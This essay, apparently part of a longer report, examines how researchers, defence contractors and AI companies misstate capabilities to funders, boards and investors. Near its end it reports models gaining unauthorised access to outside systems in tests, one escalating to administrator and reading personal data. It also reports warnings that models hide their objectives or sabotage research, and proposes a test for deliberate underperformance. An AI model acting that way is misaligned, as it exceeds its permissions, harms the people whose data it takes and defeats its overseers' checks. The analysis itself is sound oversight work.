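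The second argument depends on treating the early strain as the parent. That choice is defensible because the early strain supplied the backbone, and EcoHealth's 2016 condition would have used the same comparison. But a funder worried about an Omicron-like virus that evades immunity would also want a comparison with Omicron. The first argument shows a gap in the notification rules, since a laboratory can use federally funded tools for a privately funded experiment. NIAID had reason to feel badly informed, but the case is weak evidence that the university concealed anything it had a duty to disclose.

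### Changing descriptions of airborne bird flu

A researcher can also change how dangerous a result sounds without changing the data. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, an NIH-funded Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Press reports at the time described a lethal virus that spread as easily as seasonal flu. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that journals leave key details out of his paper and a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka.

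Fouchier gave a milder description at a meeting in Washington in February 2012. He said the virus spread less well than seasonal flu and that ferrets that caught it through the air did not die. It killed ferrets when researchers put a large dose directly into their windpipes. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

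The virus sounded most dangerous when Fouchier was announcing a success and least dangerous when he needed permission to publish. He may have been adjusting the message to his audience, or journalists may have exaggerated his talk and he was correcting them, as he said. Unlike Speer, the board could read the manuscripts, so it did not have to rely on either description.

### The mpox experiment and Congress

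NIH has also been accused of misleading its overseers. In 2022 Bernard Moss, a NIAID scientist, told the journal *Science* that he planned to move genes from a deadlier type of mpox virus, clade I, into the milder clade II that was then spreading worldwide. The House Energy and Commerce Committee asked what had been proposed and who had approved it.

In June 2024 the committee's Republican staff reported that HHS and NIH had misled them for well over a year by denying that anyone had formally proposed the experiment. Documents showed that NIH's biosafety committee had approved it in 2015. HHS answered that the experiment had never taken place, and NIH said Moss's team had only moved genes in the other direction, from the milder type into the deadlier one. The congressional committee replied that it had seen no documents proving this.

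HHS's answer addresses safety but not the complaint, because an experiment can be approved without being carried out. If the committee quoted the earlier denials correctly, they were false. Whether they were also dishonest depends on whether the officials who wrote them knew about an approval given seven years earlier. The case also concerns a planned experiment, so there was no result to withhold.

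### New rules from 2024

In May 2024 the White House published a single policy for two kinds of risky research. The first is research on listed dangerous agents whose results can be used for good or harm, known as dual-use research. The second is work that could create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Scientists must assess their own projects before and during the work, and refer any that might qualify to a committee at their institution, which involves the federal funder. The policy relies on what scientists can "reasonably" anticipate, which avoids disputes over measurements such as logs and titres but leaves more to the judgement of the scientist who wants to do the experiment.

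The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order called for grant terms that could bar a researcher or institution from federal life-science funding for up to five years after a violation, the same length as EcoHealth's ban. It also called for a strategy on research done without federal money, which would address the gap in the Boston case.

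The 120-day deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement policy. NIH had already told its grant holders to search their own projects for work that met the order's definition and report it by the end of June. A heavier penalty gives scientists more reason to comply once they know a project is covered, but also more reason to decide that a borderline project is not covered, or to avoid the measurement that would show it is.

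## In which direction do defence contractors misreport what their systems can do?

Defence contractors mostly overstate what their systems can do. A company that wants a weapons contract has to persuade the government that the weapon will work, and a programme that looks weak may lose its funding to another. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, reported in *Fleet Ballistic Missile Program Offers Lessons for Successful Programs* (1990) that more than twenty years of official studies had repeatedly found rising costs, late deliveries and performance shortfalls. In a dissertation on five military technologies, including missile defence and hypersonic weapons, Rand (2025) found that American decisions about them often led to over-investment.

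Neither pattern proves dishonesty, since engineers can sincerely overestimate their systems. Understated capabilities are also less likely to be recorded, because nobody has a reason to hold an inquiry when a missile flies further than its maker promised.

### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried to build a laser that would use the energy of a nuclear explosion to fire X-rays at Soviet missiles. The University of California ran the laboratory under a government contract. Roy Woodruff, who managed the laser work, came to believe that two colleagues, Lowell Wood and the hydrogen bomb designer Edward Teller, were giving officials an inflated picture of it. In a grievance letter quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1987), Woodruff complained of "overly optimistic, technically incorrect statements". The newspaper added that promising reports on the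 laser had helped the laboratory win more federal money.

Teller wrote the first disputed letter in December 1983, to George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser. He reported that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction. He wanted to call the agreement "solid qualitative", meaning a looser match, and to say that nobody could judge the weapon's feasibility without more experiments. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred not to send it, reasoning that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

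A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, about a newer design called Super-Excalibur. He wrote that a single laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles came into its field of view. Nobody had yet tried the design in a nuclear test. In another draft letter, Woodruff estimated that at current funding the laboratory would not reach even the older design's brightness that century. He called a weapon like the one Teller described "not impossible, but very unlikely".

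Batzel preferred not to send that letter either, partly because it discussed budgets outside the normal channel. Woodruff spent about two hours making his case to Nitze in person but left him nothing in writing. He never presented it to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller, or to William Casey, the director of the CIA, whom Wood had briefed.

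A congressman asked GAO to investigate. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) reported that the laboratory's official briefings, including Woodruff's own, had contained claims similar to most of those he objected to. Sixteen days after the date on his first unsent correction, Woodruff addressed a memorandum to Keyworth that described two of the three measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions and only the third as in "qualitative" agreement. The auditors found no agreed figure separating the two terms. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about whether Teller's and Wood's statements were accurate.

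GAO compared Teller's statements with the official briefings without checking whether the briefings were correct, so it showed that the briefings made similar claims, but not that Teller was right. It did not check whether the briefings also described a desk-sized weapon, which was his most striking claim. Batzel told a House committee in 1986 that no data supported that claim. Wood's CIA briefing relied on test results that the laboratory later found to be wrong. GAO (1986) had described the laser as a research programme with many unresolved issues. In 1989 a congressman demanded that GAO retract its 1988 report as "misleading, and biased", but GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

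John Foster, who investigated for the Department of Energy, noted that the officials did not feel misled. They thought Teller and Wood sounded like other advocates of visionary technology. That is plausible for Keyworth, who could judge the physics, but Nitze and McFarlane were not physicists, and McFarlane never heard Woodruff's side.

### The A-12 bomber

The A-12 was meant to be a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas won the development contract in January 1988, with a target price of $4.4 billion and a ceiling of $4.8 billion. On 26 April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the aircraft would fly by early 1991 and that development would stay under the ceiling. Five weeks later, according to GAO, the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be significantly late, that they could not absorb the cost overrun,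 and that they could not meet some performance specifications.

Chester Paul Beach, the Navy lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the contractors had discovered growing cost and schedule problems but had not alerted the Navy in good time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down*. Some bad news also went no further inside the government, where somebody put away a report on the aircraft's problems and forgot it. The programme was so secret that people passed on information by word of mouth, and officials who worked for Cheney could not examine it. IMA, an accountants' institute that uses the A-12 as a teaching case, notes that there were many cost estimates of varying quality, and that top leaders received unreasonably optimistic information from people trying to save the programme.

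The Navy was the contractors' client, but it also had to report to Cheney, and it wanted the aircraft. Time reported that Vice Admiral Richard Gentz lost his command because the oversight system he ran had failed to alert the Pentagon. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, resigned in December 1990, two days after the department's inspector general testified about the affair. This account comes from *The A-12 Cost Overrun* by Abba (2026), the Pentagon's former senior analyst of contract performance. Cheney cancelled the aircraft the next month, after the government had spent almost $2.7 billion on the development contract.

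The contractors sued, arguing among other things that the government had withheld what it knew about building stealth aircraft. In 2011 the Supreme Court left that claim undecided because trying it would have exposed military secrets.

### The submarine missiles

The office that built the US Navy's submarine missiles, from Polaris in 1960 to Trident II in 1990, is the most likely exception. It spent decades avoiding firm commitments on the missiles' accuracy.

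A missile aimed at a city can miss by half a mile and still destroy much of it, but one aimed at an underground silo has to land close by. Against a silo, halving the typical miss is as effective as making the warhead eight times as powerful. The Air Force wanted to destroy silos, while the Navy's office preferred to threaten cities, which gave it a mission of its own. Spinardi (1990), in *Why the US Navy went for Hard-Target Counterforce in Trident II*, found that the office treated accuracy and explosive yield as goals rather than requirements, so a missile that fell short of them could still go to sea. Polaris went to sea in November 1960 with less range and yield than the Navy had wanted.

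The office was also slow to accept better technology. When the contractor Kearfott offered a guidance system that corrected the missile's course by sighting a star, the Navy adopted it only under pressure from the Defense Department. A public debate then drew Congress's attention to the missile's accuracy, and critics worried that a weapon able to destroy Soviet silos would undermine mutual deterrence. The government cancelled the system as a result in December 1969, and the Navy's leaders seemed to have little objection.

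James Schlesinger, who became Defense Secretary in 1973, wanted missiles accurate enough for limited strikes on military targets. He later told the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, author of *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), that he had to "push" the office developing Trident I. Its engineers doubted that they could improve much on that missile, and they estimated that trying would cost $1.5 billion, a figure they may have set high on purpose. In 1974 the office promoted Trident II in a booklet that mentioned neither accuracy nor yield. By 1977 its engineers had made significant progress, and they eventually expected Trident II to miss by about 120 metres, compared with roughly 400 metres for Trident I.

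According to Spinardi, the Navy in 1973 lacked the statistical models to explain why its missiles missed. It could hardly have been hiding an accuracy it did not yet know how to achieve, even though an organisation invites suspicion when it calls a task difficult and expensive and then accomplishes it. Schlesinger discussed the problem with Admiral Levering Smith, the head of the office, and they agreed on a programme to investigate it. Even then, the Defense Department did not impose an accuracy requirement.

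The Navy also reported some good results. According to an internal account from around 1960, the Polaris submarine's navigation system could hold its position to within an eighth of a mile, when the requirement was a quarter. The account included a request to keep the missile's guidance results from the news media, but also recorded that the Navy had used these successes to argue to its funders for speeding up the programme. GAO later found that open communication had helped the programme succeed, and that some contractors could earn bonuses for accuracy. The navigation contractor's final bonus on Trident II depended on how its equipment performed during the first 32 patrols, which gave it a financial reason to reveal good performance.

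A contractor can make a cautious promise without understating what its system can do. Suppose engineers expect a missile to miss by 300 metres but see a one-in-ten chance that it will miss by more than 500. They can promise 500 metres and hide nothing, as long as they also tell the sponsor that they expect 300. If they present 500 as their best estimate, they understate the missile's accuracy. GAO praised the programme for consistently meeting or beating its goals, which is easier when the goals include a margin for error.

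The evidence mostly fits contractors making cautious promises. The $1.5 billion estimate is the best reason to suspect something beyond caution, and a lower private estimate from the same period would change this conclusion.

Congress may have been less well informed than the Defense Secretary. Some officials saw Trident as a chance to acquire a silo-destroying missile while presenting it as a general improvement in range and accuracy, so that Congress would not look too closely. Spinardi (1994) writes in *The improved accuracy programme and Trident II* that extra range was an "uncontroversial way of justifying the new missile". Smith warned that if people came to see the submarine as a way to sell a bigger missile, "we will have lost a great deal of credibility". After the 1969 cancellation, anyone who wanted an accurate missile had reason to play down its accuracy to Congress.

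### What procurement law punishes

The truthful cost or pricing data statute, which began in 1962 as the Truth in Negotiations Act, applies mainly to large contracts that the government negotiates without competition. The contractor must disclose the facts that a prudent buyer or seller would expect to affect the price significantly, and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If they were not, the government can recover the amount by which the defective data raised the price.

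The statute covers understated efficiency, because pricing data include changes in production methods and trends in labour efficiency. Suppose a missile maker has learned to build a guidance unit in 600 hours but negotiates as if it still needed 1,000. At $100 an hour, hiding this gain adds $40,000 to the cost of each unit. A factory manager does much the same when he hides efficiency gains to keep next year's target low.

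The False Claims Act applies to anyone who makes a false claim for government money, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Violators owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, and an employee who sues on the government's behalf can keep a share. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a misleading half-truth can break the law if the omitted fact was material to the government's decision to pay. A contractor that bills for a radar while hiding that it failed its range test clearly risks liability, but if a radar's range exceeds what the contract requires, the government has received what it paid for.

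The standard federal contract clauses do not impose a general duty to report performance beyond the specification, though some come close. A contract can require the contractor to deliver full test reports, which lets the client see unexpectedly good results as well as bad ones. Research contracts usually oblige a company to disclose inventions it makes during the work. Value-engineering clauses let a contractor keep part of the savings if it proposes a cheaper way to meet a requirement, which rewards it for revealing what it can do.

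A separate criminal statute covers lying, as opposed to staying silent. It prohibits deliberate false statements to federal officials about material facts, whether they overstate or understate what a system can do.

AI suppliers often fall outside the pricing rules. The statute exempts commercial products and services, and Anthropic received its 2025 Pentagon award as an "other transaction", a type of agreement exempt from most procurement statutes. If the Pentagon wants to know everything a model can do, it generally has to ask or write a disclosure requirement into the agreement.

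### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic told the Pentagon that its models were not good enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved. The company did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude in such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

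Dario Amodei published Anthropic's refusal the day before the deadline. He rejected mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. His argument about fully autonomous weapons concerned capability. He wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He acknowledged that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

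Pentagon officials mainly replied that the decision was not Anthropic's to make. Sean Parnell, the chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, accused Amodei of trying to personally control the military. Both arguments would hold even if Amodei was right about reliability.

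About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures, finding they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the Pentagon had made under a different law, and neither ruling depended on whether Claude could be trusted with a weapon.

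The Pentagon has meanwhile moved most of its AI work off the company's models. Neither side appears to have published a test that would settle the reliability claim.

### How could the client tell a limit from a refusal?

Amodei may have been giving an engineering judgement, putting a moral objection in technical terms, or both. A company can sincerely think a model is unreliable and also not want it in a weapon even if it were reliable. He understated Claude's capability only if he believed it was reliable enough, and no evidence has surfaced that he believed this.

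His statement weakly supports the engineering reading. He refused surveillance openly on principle, so he was evidently willing to object without a technical excuse, and he left room to change his mind about weapons. But a company that wanted to refuse politely might have written the same thing, and offering joint research commits it to little if it expects the client to decline.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, but said the deal also ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons, so its behaviour does not settle the matter either. A rival that did promise a reliable weapon would have the usual commercial reason to exaggerate.

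"Reliable enough" is as vague as "quantitative agreement" was at Livermore. The Pentagon could have asked Anthropic to name a maximum error rate for a defined task. If Anthropic did so, and agreed to drop its objection once a model stayed below that rate, they could settle the question by testing. If no error rate would change the company's mind, its objection is a matter of policy, and the company should say so.

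Internal records from before the dispute would help too. If engineers wrote about the same failures when no contract was at stake, that would be good evidence that the company believed what it later told its client. Notes calling the model ready for such work would be evidence that it didn't.

Developers train models to refuse some violent requests, so a model might do badly on a targeting test that it has the skill to pass. The client could get around this by setting the same problem in two versions. In one, the model searches drone images for missile launchers and decides whether to fire. In the other, it searches equally blurred images for diseased trees and decides whether to spray, with the same time pressure and number of decoys.

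| Result on the trees | Result on the launchers | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many errors | Many errors | A real limit on reliability |
| Few errors | Refusals | Training against violent tasks |
| Few errors | Many errors but no refusals | Deliberate underperformance, or a harder task than its twin |
| Few errors | Few errors | The model is more reliable at this task than the supplier suggested |

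A supplier with a real reliability problem should be able to demonstrate it with relatively few trials. If a model makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases, 150 independent trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Proving that a model is reliable takes far more work. To show with 95% confidence that it errs in fewer than one case in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Those trials would also have to resemble combat, where an enemy is trying to fool the system.

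"Not reliable enough" could therefore mean that Anthropic had seen Claude fail, or only that nobody had tested it enough to vouch for it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for rigorous, realistic testing before the weapons enter service, so the Pentagon would need such trials even if its supplier had not objected.

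## What have AI company boards and investors been told?

A company's directors mostly depend on its executives for information, whereas the Pentagon can run its own trials if it doubts what a supplier tells it about a model. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. This is the best-documented dispute over what an AI developer told its board. Much of the evidence emerged in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial.

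### The accusations against Altman

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023, made the best-known accusation in a podcast interview. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said of its November 2022 launch, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

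OpenAI's directors did not hear about ChatGPT's launch beforehand, but they were probably not kept unaware of a new capability. Developers had been able to use a closely related model since March 2022, so a director who had tried it would have known roughly what ChatGPT could do. OpenAI called the launch a low-key research preview, and management seems not to have expected so much demand. Whether Altman broke a duty depends on whether the board had asked to hear about launches in advance.

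Other accusations concern a safety committee that OpenAI ran with Microsoft. In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the company's next model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes this episode and adds that Altman did not tell the board about a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India without the committee's approval. Microsoft at first denied running such a test, but in June 2024 it confirmed to *The New York Times* that small trials of its search engine Bing had used an early version of the model. This confirmation does not establish when Altman knew about the test or why he did not mention it.

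Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had said a model needed no safety review. Hagey had reported in 2025 on what appears to be the same episode. In Hagey's version, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the committee's review, but the company's top lawyer told her he had not said that.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further at the trial, contending that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely told others that it needed none. When Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, about this, Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. But Schizer was a paid witness for Musk and was assuming that Molo's facts were true. Altman also allegedly made the statement to Murati, one of his own executives,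 so it would have misled the directors only if it reached them.

| Alleged failure | Main evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Launching ChatGPT without telling the board | Toner and Zilis | A launch |
| Saying the committee had approved three GPT-4 enhancements when it had approved one | Toner, in Hagey's reporting | Safety procedure |
| Not reporting Microsoft's test in India | Hagey's reporting, with Microsoft's confirmation of the test | A launch and safety procedure |
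| Saying a model needed no safety review | Murati's testimony | Safety procedure |
| Not telling the board that he owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund | Toner, and Hagey's reporting | Money |

None of the witnesses in these cases describes Altman withholding a capability result from the board. But the procedural failures could still have left directors unaware of such a result. A safety review produces test results or brings existing ones to people who can stop a release. A director who hears that the committee has approved three features has little reason to ask what the tests found. If the committee never reviewed two of them, perhaps nobody tested those two.

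### Was there a hidden breakthrough?

A few days after the firing, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). The system could reportedly solve some school-level mathematics problems, which the researchers took as a sign that much greater ability would follow. If Altman had hidden it from the directors, this would be the clearest case of a developer concealing a capability from its board.

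The evidence is against the claim that Altman hid a technical advance from his board. Toner disputed the idea that such an advance had frightened the directors. The day before the board fired him, Altman told a conference audience that he had recently been in the room for a major advance. He probably would not have said this publicly if he were trying to hide it from the board.

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his firing. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or what the company had told investors. The firm found that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal".

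The review is weak evidence that Altman was honest, because OpenAI published only a summary and the firm was working for OpenAI, which had already reinstated him. On the supposed breakthrough, however, its findings match Toner's account, and she had good reason to mention one if she knew of it.

### How strong is the testimony?

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote to fire him. At the board's request, he prepared a document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that the document was 52 pages long. Tasha McCauley, another director who voted for the firing, said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati said Altman told one person one thing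 and another person "completely the opposite".

These accounts are not fully independent, because at least three of the witnesses had influenced one another before the board voted. In an earlier deposition, Sutskever said that most of the screenshots in his document had come from Murati. Toner said the decision began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

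Several also had an interest in the outcome. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Murati and Sutskever have both founded companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also has a stake in OpenAI, which he valued at about $7 billion, and he helped its defence by testifying that nobody had promised it would stay a non-profit. He and Murati had both supported Altman's return, so their sworn testimony that he was deceptive counts for more than the same accusation from someone who had always wanted him gone.

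Altman replied that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person" and that there had been "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He denied intending to deceive the directors, which leaves open whether they received false information.

Toner answers that Altman had an innocent explanation for each incident, but that the incidents together made him impossible to believe. This is a reasonable way to judge someone, but a few honest errors can look like a pattern when they are listed together. If an honest chief executive tells the board 300 things over several years and gets 1% of them wrong, directors who look back through the record will find about three errors.

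The direction of the errors is more informative, because all three GPT-4 episodes made safety procedures look better than they were. If honest errors were equally likely to make the company look better or worse, all three would make it look better one time in eight. Even that figure overstates the case against Altman, because directors collecting evidence of dishonesty would have had little reason to record a mistake that made the company look bad.

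The testimony is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's board received unreliable information about launches and safety reviews, but weaker evidence that Altman planned this. The trial could not settle whether he had lied to his directors. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust by turning towards profit, and a jury could find for or against him without deciding whether Altman had lied.

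### The clause that ended Microsoft's rights

The directors were not very forthcoming either. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that his company had asked the board for clarity about the firing. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI earlier that year, and their contract gave Microsoft an unusual reason to care how capable OpenAI's models were.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but the two companies could argue for years over whether a model met that definition.

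WIRED reported in June 2025 that the contract contained two tests. Under the first, OpenAI's board could decide on its own that the company had reached AGI as the charter defined it, which would end Microsoft's access to the new technology. The second, added in 2023, depended on the ability to generate a set amount of profit (the $100 billion mentioned earlier), and Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had passed it.

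OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit from a delay. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft 20% of it until reaching AGI, each year of delay would be worth $10 billion to Microsoft. Nadella had already dismissed the idea of a company announcing its own AGI milestone as "benchmark hacking" in a February 2025 podcast interview. He may well have been right, but Microsoft also had a large financial interest in that view.

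OpenAI had reasons to be cautious about declaring AGI too. A declaration would have attracted regulators and probably started a legal fight with the company that supplied most of its computing power. OpenAI could also use the threat of a declaration as leverage until it made one.

The expert panel that the companies added in October 2025 was to start work only "once AGI is declared by OpenAI". It could have caught an exaggerated claim, but it had no role if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it.

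### The "Five Levels" paper

The same WIRED report described an unpublished OpenAI paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". A version dated September 2024 set out a five-level scale and placed most of OpenAI's models at the time on the first level, where a system uses language fluently and does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. It described some models as approaching the second level.

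OpenAI prepared the paper for release but did not publish it. WIRED's sources said one reason was the contract with Microsoft, because specific statements about the levels could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. OpenAI said the paper was an early attempt to classify stages of capability and was not a scientific research paper.

Even if the sources were right about the motive, OpenAI was holding back a modest assessment rather than hiding a strong model. Microsoft could have quoted that assessment if OpenAI had declared AGI a year later. Microsoft could already learn what OpenAI's models could do by testing them itself, but the paper would have given it a written statement of how OpenAI's own researchers rated them.

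The company may also have shelved the paper for ordinary reasons, since researchers often abandon drafts that their colleagues find unconvincing. An internal message explaining the decision would be much better evidence than anonymous recollections of it.

### The dispute over o1

Microsoft also complained that OpenAI had not given it documentation on how it trained o1, a new model that worked through a problem step by step before answering. The Information reported in March 2025 that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, had confronted OpenAI staff about this on a video call in autumn 2024 and accused OpenAI of failing to keep its side of the companies' agreement.

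OpenAI had released a preview of o1 to the public that September, along with its scores on mathematics and programming tests, so Microsoft knew what the model could do and was asking how to build one. Withholding a method can harm a partner's business, but it conceals a capability only if the method would show that much stronger models are about to follow. That may have been true of o1, because the technique produced better results as OpenAI used more computing power. OpenAI had published that trend too, but without detailing its method.

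Whether OpenAI broke its contract with Microsoft depends on wording that neither company has made public. Their October 2025 agreement was more explicit, apparently because the two companies had found that they could understand "access to the technology" differently. It defined Microsoft's research rights as rights to "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", lasting until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

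The AGI clause ended on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The change is like fixing the target in the factory example. OpenAI's payments no longer depend on how capable its models are, so this part of the deal gives it no reason to make them seem stronger or weaker.

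### Investors with no product to judge

After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Investors put in $1 billion that September and reportedly another $2 billion by April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. The company has released no model, so investors cannot compare its promises with a product.

Little is public about what Safe Superintelligence's investors heard. Daniel Gross, a co-founder who has since left, told Reuters in 2024 that the company wanted investors who supported a "straight shot" to safe superintelligence and a couple of years of research before any product. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that co-founder Ilya Sutskever had told associates he was climbing "a different mountain" from the one he had worked on at OpenAI, and that it showed early signs of promise.

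There is no public evidence that Safe Superintelligence has kept a result from anyone entitled to it, but this arrangement would make it easy to hide a capability. The company has no launch dates or customers, so an investor who hears nothing for a year can't tell whether research has stalled or succeeded. The investors accepted that silence when they bought their shares, though some may have negotiated for regular technical briefings as a condition of investing.

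Because the company has no revenue, it also has an unusually strong reason to exaggerate to its investors. But it might hide a success if it feared they would press it to sell the model before it was safe.

### What securities law requires

US law forbids fraud in the sale of shares in any company, including a private one such as Safe Superintelligence. A company that offers shares to the public must also file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, followed by quarterly and annual reports. These filings must describe the business, the main risks to it, and any known trends likely to affect its results. The rules do not require a list of trained models or the results of dangerous-capability tests.

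The company must also disclose any further facts needed to keep its statements from misleading investors. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. A developer does not violate the main anti-fraud rule merely by saying nothing about an unreleased model. But if it says that its models cannot take over a company's network while its latest one does so in tests, its statement is at best a half-truth.

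The omitted fact also has to be *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, the Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that probability should be weighed against magnitude. If a laboratory is worth $500 billion and a test suggests a 10% chance that a new model will add $200 billion, the expected gain is $20 billion, or 4% of the company's value, which many investors would want to know about. The same calculation applies to bad news, such as a 10% chance that the model causes a disaster.

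In *Basic*, a company understated its prospects by denying that it was in merger talks. Shareholders who sold after the denials sued because they had missed the higher price that the merger brought. The law therefore protects people who sell for too little as well as those who pay too much.

A mining case is even closer to that of a laboratory that hides a success. In November 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled into a very rich body of copper and zinc ore in Ontario. It kept the result secret while it bought the surrounding land, and some of its officers and employees bought its shares in the meantime. When rumours spread the following April, the company issued a press release that called them exaggerated and the evidence inconclusive. Four days later it announced a strike of at least 25 million tons of ore.

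A federal appeals court ruled in 1968 that Texas Gulf Sulphur had a legitimate reason to keep its ore discovery secret, but that insiders who knew about it could not buy shares until the public knew too. The trial judge later found that the company's press release playing down the discovery was misleading. A listed AI developer is in much the same position when a test shows that an unreleased model is far better than expected. It can usually keep the result secret for commercial or safety reasons, but it can't issue a statement playing the model down, and staff who know the result can't trade on it.

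Buyers in an initial public offering have stronger protection. If the registration statement contains a material falsehood or misleading omission, they can generally recover money from the company without proving that it intended to deceive them. But they can recover only losses, so a buyer who discovers that the company's models were better than described will usually have nothing to claim unless the hidden capability led to an accident or a ban that made the shares fall.

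Statements of opinion are harder to challenge. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. If a developer writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate", an investor would have to show that the developer did not believe this or had left out something that undercut the claim, such as a failed test.

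### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its prospectus, filed on 26 October, devoted about 69,800 words to risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares this with 15,600 words in Meta's filing.

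According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warned that a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, could sabotage this work or weaken later models. It also said that models had become better at hiding their objectives, so the company's ability to measure their alignment might decline.

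The filing also reported that four models had already gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

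Including these incidents was candid and probably also legally wise. In 2023 a federal appeals court covering California let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of its data as something that might happen when it already had. A developer that warned only that its models "could" break into other companies' systems, after four of them had done so, would have risked a similar lawsuit.

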